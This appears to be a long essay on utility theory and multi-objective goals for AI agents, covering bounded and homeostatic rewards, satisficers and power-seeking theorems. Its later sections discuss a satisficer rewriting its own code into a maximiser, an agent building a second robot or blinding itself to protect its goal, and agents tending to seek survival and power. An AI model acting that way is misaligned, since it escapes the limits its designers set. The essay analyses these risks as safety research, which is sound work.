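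In Demski's example, there are two worlds and three options, whose utilities in each world are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (2, 2). Neither (10, 1) nor (1, 10) beats (2, 2) in both worlds. But whatever the probabilities of the two worlds, at least one of them has an expected utility of 5.5 or more, so (2, 2) never maximises expected utility. If the agent can randomise, (2, 2) is also dominated, because tossing a fair coin to choose between (10, 1) and (1, 10) gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each world.

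Demski prefers this argument to money pumps because it shows how an agent could do better rather than how it could be exploited. But the theorem assumes much of what the coherence argument is meant to prove. The agent must already have a utility for each action in each world, and so must already have the complete and transitive preferences that Thornley mentions in *There are no coherence theorems*. It must also value a coin toss at its expected utility within each world, or it would have no reason to prefer 5.5 on average to a certain 2.

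Demski sketches a way to avoid assuming this by treating each result of the coin toss as part of the world. But then tossing the coin is no longer better in every world, because the agent gets only 1 if the coin lands the wrong way. Demski fills this gap with another theorem, but that theorem also needs a substantive assumption, that the agent's preferences are separable.

The probabilities in the theorem also needn't be the agent's own. An agent that is 99% confident of being in the first world can choose (1, 10) without following a dominated strategy, even though its own beliefs give that option an expected value of 1.09 and give (10, 1) an expected value of 9.91. The choice is consistent with the theorem because some other beliefs would justify it.

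### Games with infinitely many possibilities

The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. *Let's look for coherence theorems* disproves the conjecture that, in games that can last infinitely many turns, every strategy either maximises expected utility or is dominated.

The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number, in which the player can refuse to play or pick a number. Picking the hidden number is worse than refusing, and picking any other number is better. Refusing is undominated because any pick might be the hidden number.

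But refusing never maximises expected utility. Suppose winning has a utility of 1, refusing 0 and losing −1,000,000. Picking any number whose probability is less than 1 in 1,000,001 then has a higher expected utility than refusing. Such a number must exist, because infinitely many probabilities at least that large would add up to more than 1. The same reasoning works however bad losing is, as long as the utilities are finite.

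A commenter objected that the player who refuses is passing up free money, since the odds of losing can be as small as the player likes. The post's author replied that the objection can't appeal to odds, because the conjecture was supposed to show that the player must act as if there were odds. The complete class theorem covers single-turn games, at least when everything is finite. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

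### Combining sub-utilities

If we replace worlds with people, the same geometry shows that an efficient collective decision maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955. We can apply his theorem to a single agent by replacing the people with sub-utilities, functions that score how well the agent meets each of its goals.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be the sub-utilities, and suppose that:

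- the agent's overall preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that some utility function $u$ represents them;
- whenever two lotteries have the same expected score on every sub-utility, the agent is indifferent between them.

The second condition is called Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem states that there are then constants $c, w_1, \dots, w_k$ such that

$$u(\omega) = c + \sum_{i=1}^k w_i u_i(\omega) \quad \text{for every outcome } \omega.$$

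Pareto indifference implies that the expected value of $u$ is a function $f$ of the expected sub-utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages both their expected sub-utilities and their expected values of $u$. So $f$ of an average is always the average of the $f$s, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

Some weights could be negative, in which case the agent would value an outcome less for doing better on one of its goals. We can rule this out by also requiring the agent to prefer one lottery to another whenever the first does better on every sub-utility.

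For a group of people, the theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Andrew Critch found that when their probabilities differ, an efficient policy changes the weights as evidence comes in, giving more influence to those whose predictions turn out better. Demski compares this to people betting their share of control. A single agent usually applies one set of probabilities to all of its goals, so this complication needn't arise.

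### When an even split beats a coin toss

Suppose an agent needs food and water, and can get (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4), where the numbers are its scores for food and water. The option (0.4, 0.4) is efficient because each of the others is worse on one goal. But it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the two scores. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the other two options has a weighted sum of at least 0.5.

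The hyperplane argument fails because three separate points don't form a convex set. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that no linear weighting favours results in a concave region of the efficient set, and offers this as one reason to give artificial agents several rewards instead of one.

We can make the set convex by letting the agent toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The toss has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are better on both goals than (0.4, 0.4). An agent that still picks (0.4, 0.4) may be maximising the product of the two scores, rather than wasting food and water. That product is 0.16 for (0.4, 0.4) but 0 for either result of the toss, because the agent ends up with only food or only water.

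The product is a utility function over outcomes, so this agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The premise it rejects is Pareto indifference. Compare these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected food | Expected water | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent prefers a chance of having both to having only one, although the expected scores are the same. This isn't wasteful if food is useless to it without water. But if it faces the choice every day for 100 days and can store what it doesn't use, it should multiply the total scores rather than each day's scores. Taking food on half the days and water on the other half gives totals of (50, 50), compared with (40, 40) from the even split.

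An agent could instead care about its lowest expected score. It prefers the coin toss, whose lowest expected score is 0.5, to (0.4, 0.4). This agent satisfies Pareto indifference but breaks independence, because it is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but prefers a toss between them to either one. If (0.4, 0.4) is still available after the toss, the agent will want to swap for it whichever way the coin lands, and will always end up with it unless it keeps to its plan.

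### Rewards that ignore the past

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually Markovian, which means it depends only on the current state and action. The program adds up these rewards over time, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for Markovian rewards. They consider a rule that ranks all policies by their expected totals on each of several Markovian rewards. If a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. This result isn't a special case of Harsanyi's theorem, because there may be infinitely many possible histories, and an agent's policies can produce only some of the lotteries over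 them.

Except in degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward therefore can't express any of these rules:

- rank policies by their lowest expected total;
- put one reward first and use the others only to break ties;
- count how many rewards reach a set threshold;
- maximise one reward subject to another reaching a threshold.

The result assumes that the reward must rank every policy. For any single policy that always does the same thing in the same state, some Markovian reward makes that policy the best one. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That gives designers a good reason to care about the result, but a finished agent can still behave as if it had a single reward.

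Skalse and Abate explain why such rules fail using the example of an agent that wants to raise the lower of two reward totals. The reward it should collect next may depend on how much of each it already has, but a Markovian reward can't depend on those amounts unless the state records them.

### Goals with different discount factors

Even an agent that uses a weighted sum may need to remember the past. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the person cares mostly about playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two goals together gives these values:

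| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they put off work for another day. This repeats every day, so they always play, which is the worst plan in the table.

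Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose we combine goals with different discount factors into one set of preferences that depends only on the current state and what happens next. If every goal counts, these preferences can't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency all at once. Dynamic consistency means that the agent's preferences about what to do tomorrow don't change when tomorrow comes. The conflict disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor.

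The person's original plan discounts tomorrow's play by 0.5 and tomorrow's work by 0.9, so when tomorrow comes, play should count for only 5/9 as much relative to work. With that weight, playing for one more day before starting work is worth $\frac{5}{9} \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 3 \approx 2.98$, which is less than the 3.00 from starting work at once. The person procrastinates because they go back to equal weights every morning.

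Pitis solves this by letting the reward depend on the past, which takes one extra parameter per goal. The person then plays on the first day and works on the second, even though nothing in their surroundings has changed. Someone who saw only those two days might conclude that the person trades work against play inconsistently, but they are following a single plan with fixed weights.

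## What does an agent with many bounded goals look like?

A multi-term agent is one whose choices depend on several sub-utilities. If each sub-utility is capped at 1 and the agent picks the option with the highest expected total, that total is its utility function. The agent is therefore an expected-utility maximiser, like the one that never wanted more than three apples, and capping its goals breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

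People who propose machines with limited goals often present them as an alternative to utility maximisers. Whether these designs break an axiom depends on how the agent combines its goals.

### Four designs

The simplest design adds up terms that level off. Let $x_i$ be how much the agent has of good $i$, $s_i$ a scale for that good and $w_i$ its weight. The agent could maximise the expected value of either of these:

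$$U = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i/s_i,\, 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad U = \sum_i w_i \left(1 - e^{-x_i/s_i}\right).$$

In the first formula, $s_i$ is the satiation point. In the second, every extra unit adds something, but less than the one before, and the term reaches 0.63 at $s_i$ and 0.95 at $3s_i$. Both formulas are weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, and both agents satisfy all four axioms.

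The two agents differ when supplies are short. Suppose each has four units to divide between food and water, and both goals have a scale of 4 and a weight of 1. The first agent gets a total of 1 from every possible split, so it might take only food and go thirsty. The second gets 0.79 from an even split and 0.63 from taking only food, so it prefers the even split. A ceiling on each goal is therefore not enough to make an agent balance its goals, because the value of each extra unit also has to fall as the agent approaches the ceiling.

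A homeostatic agent, named after the way bodies keep their temperature steady, loses utility on both sides of a set point:

$$U = -\sum_i w_i (x_i - s_i)^2.$$

An agent whose loss on each good is the squared distance from a set point also satisfies all four axioms. Its expected loss on a good is the squared distance between the average and the set point, plus the variance, so it prefers averages near the set point and low variance. With a set point of 5, it prefers a certain 4 (a loss of 1) to an even chance of 3 or 7 (an expected loss of 4). The loss on each good is never below 0 but has no upper limit, so a large enough deviation in one good can outweigh everything else. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a similar term for an agent with only one goal, because a utility curve that only flattens still gives the agent a reason to collect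 more.

Other designs rule out some trades altogether. A strict priority order, in which lower goals only break ties, violates continuity, as in the example of the candy bars and sudden death. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly proposes that AI systems first remove every action that violates an active constraint, such as one against deception, and then choose among the rest. This rule also violates continuity if the system counts any chance of a violation as a violation.

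The remaining design applies its formula to average scores, not to each outcome. It maximises $u(\mathbb{E}[X])$, where $X$ is the agent's scores on its goals, while an expected-utility maximiser maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$. For example, suppose a homeostatic agent has a set point of 5 and an even chance of ending up with 0 or 10. If it applies the squared term, $-(x-5)^2$, to each outcome, its expected utility is −25. If it applies the term to the average, it gets 0, the highest possible value, although it is certain to end up with far too little or far too much. An agent that uses the average also breaks independence, because it is indifferent between 0 and 10 but prefers a coin toss between them. An agent that tries to raise its lowest expected score can break independence in the same way.

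| Design | What the agent maximises | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Satiating terms | $\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i \min(x_i/s_i, 1)$ | None |
| Homeostatic terms | $-\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i (x_i - s_i)^2$ | None |
| Strict priority | $\mathbb{E}[u_1]$, then $\mathbb{E}[u_2]$ to break ties | Continuity |
| Lowest expected score | $\min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]$ | Independence |

Vamplew and colleagues recommend formulas based on averages when the average over many repetitions matters, as it does for an agent that can store food from day to day. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how efficiently programs can learn under such formulas, calls them a natural way to express fairness or risk sensitivity. They suit fairness between goals better than caution about risk, because with only one goal, any rising function of the average ranks options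 exactly as the average does. The agent therefore gambles as readily as one that simply maximises the average.

### Gambling with enough

Suppose an agent has 4 units of a good, and someone offers to swap them for an even chance of 100 units or 3 units. The answer depends on the agent's utility function:

| Utility function | Keep 4 units | Take the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4 | 51.5 | Gamble |
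| $\min(x/4, 1)$ | 1 | 0.875 | Keep |
| $1 - e^{-x/4}$ | 0.63 | 0.76 | Gamble |
| $-(x-4)^2$ | 0 | −4,608.5 | Keep |

The agent with a satiation point of 4 gains nothing from the extra units, so it would refuse the gamble at any odds that left some chance of getting only 3. The homeostatic agent would refuse the 100 units even if they came without risk. But the agent with the exponential curve accepts the gamble, because at 4 units it is only 63% of the way to its ceiling. It would refuse if its scale were below about 1.4 units instead of 4. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to check where on the curve the agent will usually be.

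The satiating agent is cautious only once it has enough. With 1 unit, it would stake everything on a 50% chance of 4 units and a 50% chance of none, because that raises its expected utility from 0.25 to 0.5. An agent with many such goals would protect the ones it had met and might gamble heavily on the others.

### Switching between drives

An animal that is short of both food and water often deals with one need for a while and then the other. It can look inconsistent to someone who doesn't know how hungry it is, because it chooses food over water in the morning and water over food in the afternoon.

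A single utility function can produce this behaviour. Suppose the animal is 6 units short of food and 3 units short of water, and its loss is the sum of the squared shortfalls. One unit of food reduces the loss by 36 − 25 = 11, while one unit of water reduces it by 9 − 4 = 5. The animal therefore eats until the shortfalls are equal, then alternates between eating and drinking.

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning. They defined an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points, and rewarded each action by how much it reduced the drive. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent that collects the most reward ends up closest to its set points. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats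 homeostasis as an expected-utility problem and shows that this reward is the one that reduces it to ordinary reinforcement learning, provided the agent's state includes its current stock of each good.

We can combine an agent's drives into one utility function like this if the description of each outcome includes the relevant internal state, such as how hungry the agent is when food arrives. The agent must also score all those states by the same function, whichever drive is active.

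Suppose an agent has ordered water for the evening. That morning it is hungry, so it pays a cent to change the order to food. At noon it is thirsty and pays another cent to change it back. If neither feeling was evidence about what it would need in the evening, it has wasted two cents. No utility function over its money and its state in the evening fits these choices. A function over its whole history would fit them, as one does for the twitching robot, but we couldn't use it to predict anything.

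### The case for homeostatic machines

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that designers should build AI systems with bounded goals. He starts from biology, where too much of something usually harms the need it serves, and eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. A machine that maximises a plain sum of its goals may push the easiest one to an extreme and neglect the rest. If each goal has a set point, the machine gains much less from extreme actions.

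Pihlakas would apply this to safety too, because a machine with an unbounded safety goal might use all its resources to check that it had never harmed anyone. He also expects homeostatic machines to rest once they have met their goals and to accept new ones readily, though neither follows from the formula alone.

He lists several unsolved problems, and the squared formula makes some of them easy to see:

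- The penalty depends on how designers divide up the goals. One deviation of 10 costs 100, but ten deviations of 1 cost only 10 in total. A serious harm to a group could therefore look minor if designers recorded it as many small harms to individuals.
- A goal that is very hard to meet can take over. If the agent is 100 units from a set point, the next unit towards it is worth 199, compared with 5 for the thirsty animal's next unit of water. Pihlakas thinks that agents must sometimes abandon such goals.
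- Perfect balance at every moment is wasteful. An agent that kept its food and water exactly level would spend most of its time walking between them.

The first two problems come from the choice of formula and set points, so a machine could follow its utility function perfectly and still do something nobody wanted. Pihlakas's argument is a good reason to prefer set points to unlimited goals when people want a limited amount of something, but someone still has to work out how much they want.

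### Can a single reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a reward, a single number received at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. If an agent's preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can always define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has already happened.

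For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step $t$ to the beginning of any two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. Together, the five axioms hold if and only if

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

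where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it, and $r(t)$ is the reward for $t$.

A single satiating goal can pass this test. Suppose each meal takes an agent half the remaining way to full satisfaction, so one meal is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75 and three 0.875. We can get the same totals by giving a reward of 0.5 for every meal and having each meal halve the value of all later rewards, since $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875$. The method fails if the agent also has a goal of drinking, because a meal should halve the value of later meals but not of later drinks. A homeostatic goal fails even on its own, because a meal is good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one. Both problems disappear if the agent's observations include its hunger and thirst, as in Keramati and Gutkin's approach.

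Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that a fixed drive function combines many drives into one number, and that the state can account for weights that change with circumstances. But because an animal's temperature and acidity have lethal limits, they regard a drive as a constraint, a minimum standard to meet, rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a limit.

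Suppose an animal can forage in the open for 10 units of food with a 10% risk of injury, or in the bushes for 1 unit with no risk. It wants as much food as possible on average, but with no more than a 5% risk of injury, so it prefers the bushes. Now suppose it will forage only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stay in its burrow. Foraging in the open then brings 5 units on average with a 5% risk, which is within the limit, while the bushes bring half a unit. The animal now prefers the open, which violates independence. The goal also violates continuity, because an animal already at its 5% limit can't accept even the smallest chance of a riskier option.

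If the animal has to forage, its best plan is to toss a coin to choose between the open and the bushes, which brings 5.5 units on average with a risk of exactly 5%. No single reward makes this plan better than every alternative. If an injury is as bad as losing 90 units of food, the open is worth $10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 1$, the same as the bushes, so every mixture of the two is equally good. If an injury is worse than that, the animal should always choose the bushes, and if it is less bad, the animal should always choose the open.

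Bowling and colleagues also discuss constraints and agree that these can break independence and continuity. They conclude that such goals fall outside the hypothesis, while Hamidi and Deacon conclude that the hypothesis leaves out the goals of living things. Neither side disputes the mathematics, so the question is whether animals really have such goals.

Lethal limits don't show that animals violate independence. An animal that dies if its temperature leaves a certain range could maximise its chance of staying within that range. That chance is the expected value of a utility function worth 1 inside the range and 0 outside, which satisfies every axiom. To violate independence, the animal would need a risk budget, so that it treated a 1% risk and a 5% risk as equally acceptable. Only observation could establish that it has one, and Hamidi and Deacon's argument is largely conceptual. A risk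 budget also creates the same difficulty as Allais's preferences. If the animal's plan includes a coin flip, and heads leaves it facing a 10% risk, then once the coin lands heads it must either exceed its budget or abandon the plan.

There may still be practical reasons to keep goals separate. Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents made up of several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. An agent might learn faster with separate goals even if a single reward could describe its eventual behaviour.

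### Experiments with soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a way of combining goals that gives extra weight to whichever is doing badly, without ignoring the others. They call it SFELLA. It applies this function to each goal's score and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0, \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

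Losses count for much more than gains. To make up for a score of −1 on one goal, an agent needs about 4.6 on another, and to make up for −3, it needs nearly 200 million. The results therefore depend heavily on the units in which designers measure each goal. The function also has no upper limit, though it rises more and more slowly.

The researchers applied the function to the totals that the agent expected to receive, so SFELLA as tested is a rule about expected scores and can break independence. They used four small grid worlds:

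- In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor and may drop one, which breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.
- In Doors, the agent can take a short route through some doors, and should close them behind it.
- In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box that is in its way. The quickest way is to push it into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved.

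The agent received one score for doing the task and another for side effects. The researchers judged it by a third score, hidden from the agent, which deducted points for damage left at the end, such as 50 for each bottle on the floor. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, which puts side effects first until they reach an acceptable level and then maximises the task score. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during learning, followed by the score after it:

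| Task | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 / 36.00 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 1.48 / 27.42 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 / 43.64 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 28.76 / 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | −0.47 / 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 / 4.36 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −14.97 / −4.00 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold rule during learning on three of the four tasks, and about equally well on those three afterwards. Its advantage was clearest in Breakable Bottles, where an agent using the threshold rule sometimes stopped making progress early on because every action that could finish the task seemed to carry too much risk of side effects. On the fourth task, Sokoban, SFELLA remained far behind the threshold rule even after learning.

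The researchers also varied the size of the rewards. When they multiplied the side-effect score by 10, SFELLA reached 40.00 in Sokoban. When they multiplied it by 100, the plain sum also reached 40.00 in Sokoban and matched the best scores in Breakable Bottles and Doors. A plain sum with the right weights could therefore do as well as SFELLA on these tasks. SFELLA's advantage was that it needed less tuning, though it still needed some in Sokoban.

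In a separate foraging task, an agent had to collect food and water, and its supply of each ran down while it collected the other. An agent that maximised the plain sum kept to one resource because moving between them would have lowered its total. SFELLA and an older rule called MORE, which uses the bounded function $-e^{-x}$, both alternated between the two. Another version of the task added gold, which didn't run down. When gold was very valuable, SFELLA collected far more of it than MORE did, and slightly less food and water. MORE's function is almost flat for large gains, so extra gold added almost nothing to its utility.

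These are early results from small worlds with two or three goals. Later work has tried related ideas in other settings, such as a simulated walking robot in *AETDICE* (2026). The robot collapsed when trained to maximise efficiency. Adding a second term that fell steeply as the robot approached a safety threshold prevented this.

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested whether standard reinforcement-learning algorithms could learn homeostatic goals. When the goal was to eat as much as possible, DQN, a widely used algorithm, scored 19.9, as high as an agent that followed hand-written rules. When eating too much also carried a penalty, three versions of DQN scored between −90.7 and −91.6 after about a million training steps. An agent that moved at random scored −90.8, and the agent with hand-written rules scored 8.2. Keeping the layout of the world fixed raised DQN's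 best score only to −72.9.

The hand-written rules succeeded, so the task was possible and the difficulty lay in learning it. Pihlakas didn't test SFELLA or any other soft-maximin rule on these tasks, and it is unclear whether one would have helped.

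## Does an agent stop acting once its goals are satisfied?

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas expects an agent that has reached all its set points to be "content to remain idle". That would be true if the agent knew it had reached them, but an agent with any doubt can usually still do something to make it more likely that it has, even if its utility is bounded above.

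Suppose a robot's only goal is to have three apples in a box this evening. Its utility is 1 if they are there and 0 otherwise. It has counted the apples and is 99% sure that there are three, so its expected utility is 0.99. A recount would catch and correct nine out of ten possible mistakes, raising its expected utility by 0.009 to 0.999, so the robot recounts if doing so has no downside. A second recount that catches nine tenths of the remaining mistakes would add 0.0009, and a third would add 0.00009, so the gains shrink quickly but never reach zero.

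Looking into the box helps the robot only because it can then correct what it finds by adding or removing apples.

Now suppose each recount costs the robot some utility, perhaps because it wants to save its battery. If the cost is more than 0.009, the robot leaves the box alone. This table gives the number of recounts at other costs, and for a robot that starts out only 80% sure:

| Cost of a recount | Recounts if 99% sure | Recounts if 80% sure |
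|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Making the penalty for each recount ten times smaller adds only one recount, so even a small penalty soon stops the recounting. But a miscount may not be the only risk. Somebody might take an apple before the evening, so the robot could also lock the room or stand guard. The penalty also has to cover the right things. A penalty on battery use won't prevent the robot from building a second robot to guard the box if doing so uses little of the first robot's battery.

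Homeostatic agents have the same reason to keep acting, because their expected loss includes the variance of their stock. An agent whose stock averages its set point, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, has an expected loss of 0.01. It can reduce that loss by measuring its stock and correcting any deviation.

### Accepting what is good enough

A satisficer avoids this problem by accepting any option above a set threshold. If the robot's threshold is an expected utility of 0.95, being 99% sure is good enough, and it has no reason to recount, even if recounting has no downside. But many options may be good enough, and the threshold doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

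The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that wants paperclips and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong worries about how it will reach the target:

1. Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that meets its target.
2. A maximiser with the same utility function could follow that strategy or a better one.
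3. So the satisficer would also meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser.
4. For a machine that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy itself.

He allows an exception when others would penalise the agent for being a maximiser. Otherwise, nothing in a satisficer's design gives it a reason not to become a maximiser. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers specifically rule it out.

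A commenter asked whether a satisficer would be equally satisfied to stay as it was. If staying a satisficer also meets the target, the design allows the agent to rewrite itself as a maximiser but doesn't favour doing so. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not, because an agent content just to remain one would never get anything done.

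The commenter is right about cases where an ordinary plan is also good enough. In those cases, Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer might become a maximiser, so the word "want" in his title is too strong. How likely this is depends on the order in which the agent considers its options and how it breaks ties. The possibility is still a problem for anyone who relies on the threshold for safety, especially if one of the first options the agent finds is rewriting its own code.

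Sometimes a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Another commenter, BruceyB, imagined Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected total to 9.

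Sally could also meet her target by resolute choice, planning to refuse the 9 and then doing so. She would then act exactly like a maximiser, but only because her target equals the most she can expect to get. With a target of 8.4, either plan would be good enough.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to expected or actual paperclips. As one commenter pointed out, Armstrong's satisficer would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that maximised the expected value of $\min(\text{paperclips}, 9)$ would choose a sure 9 over that gamble, but it is still a maximiser, like the robot that recounts its apples, and only its utility is capped. A satisficer required never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold again could comply by blinding itself once it reached the threshold, because it would then receive no evidence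 that could lower its expected utility.

### Counting possible goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines what agents tend to do across many possible goals. It finds that maximisers share some tendencies with many satisficers and with agents that choose partly at random.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost will kill him, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. If Pac-Man is a maximiser, he chooses death only under the two assignments that give it a utility of 10. In either of these, he goes for the cherry if we swap its utility with that of death, and for the apple if we swap the apple's instead. So for each assignment that leads to death, two lead to survival.

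To generalise this, let $\theta$ be the agent's goal, or whatever else we can change to steer its choices. The variants of $\theta$ are the goals we get by permuting it, such as the six assignments above. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. A variant favours $B$ if it makes the agent more likely to choose an outcome in $B$ than one in $A$. The agent is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for each $\theta$, there are $n$ permutations such that:

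- each one turns every variant that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$;
- the resulting goals are all among those we are considering;
- no two of the permutations ever produce the same goal from variants that favour $A$.

The theorem is that at least $n$ times as many variants then favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $k$ variants favour $A$, each of the $n$ permutations turns them into $k$ different variants that favour $B$. No two permutations produce the same variant, so at least $nk$ variants favour $B$.

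In Pac-Man's case, $n$ is 2. Turner and Tadepalli call survival power-seeking because it keeps more outcomes within reach. This is how often each of four ways of choosing favours survival across the six assignments:

| How Pac-Man chooses | Favours survival | Favours death | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with probability proportional to $e^{u}$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
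| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last row describes a satisficer. The theorem holds for it because no assignment makes it favour death, but its tendency to favour survival is weaker than the maximiser's, since most assignments leave it equally likely to live or die.

The theorem covers all four ways of choosing because each depends only on the utilities, not on which outcome has which utility. It also covers quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of their options, for the same reason. This symmetry also means that in every row, Pac-Man's average chance of dying across the six assignments is exactly one third, the same as if he picked an outcome at random.

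A satisficer that considers its options in a fixed order needn't have this symmetry. If it considers death first and accepts anything worth at least 3, it dies under four of the six assignments. Designers might be able to use this, because a machine that always considered switching itself off first would switch off whenever that was good enough.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword, but stays in the first, which contains a key. The key must then be worth more to the algorithm than the sword, and swapping their values will make it leave.

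### From counts to predictions

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove people will build power-seeking machines. To predict what a machine will do, we also need to know which goals it is likely to have and what its options are.

The count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the ghost could catch Pac-Man in any of four places, and we count these as different outcomes. There are then four ways to die and two ways to survive. If we assign six different utilities to these outcomes in every possible order, a maximiser dies in two thirds of the assignments.

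Designers don't pick goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Designers may find it hard to choose good goals, but he thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) grants that an agent's desires might be random, but finds only limited tendencies in what the agent chooses. He draws the desirability of each possible world independently at random, from distributions with the same average. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. When it has three or more acts to choose from, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. It also tends to keep its current desires and to favour acts that give it more choices later.

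The last of these tendencies resembles Pac-Man's, but it isn't the same as a tendency to survive. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives roulette, it faces the same choice again. Most available plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one in six chance of dying each time.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

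Gallow and Thorstad distinguish what would help an agent from what it has reason to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't think becoming one is worth the time. A robot whose only goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources or improve its own intelligence. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

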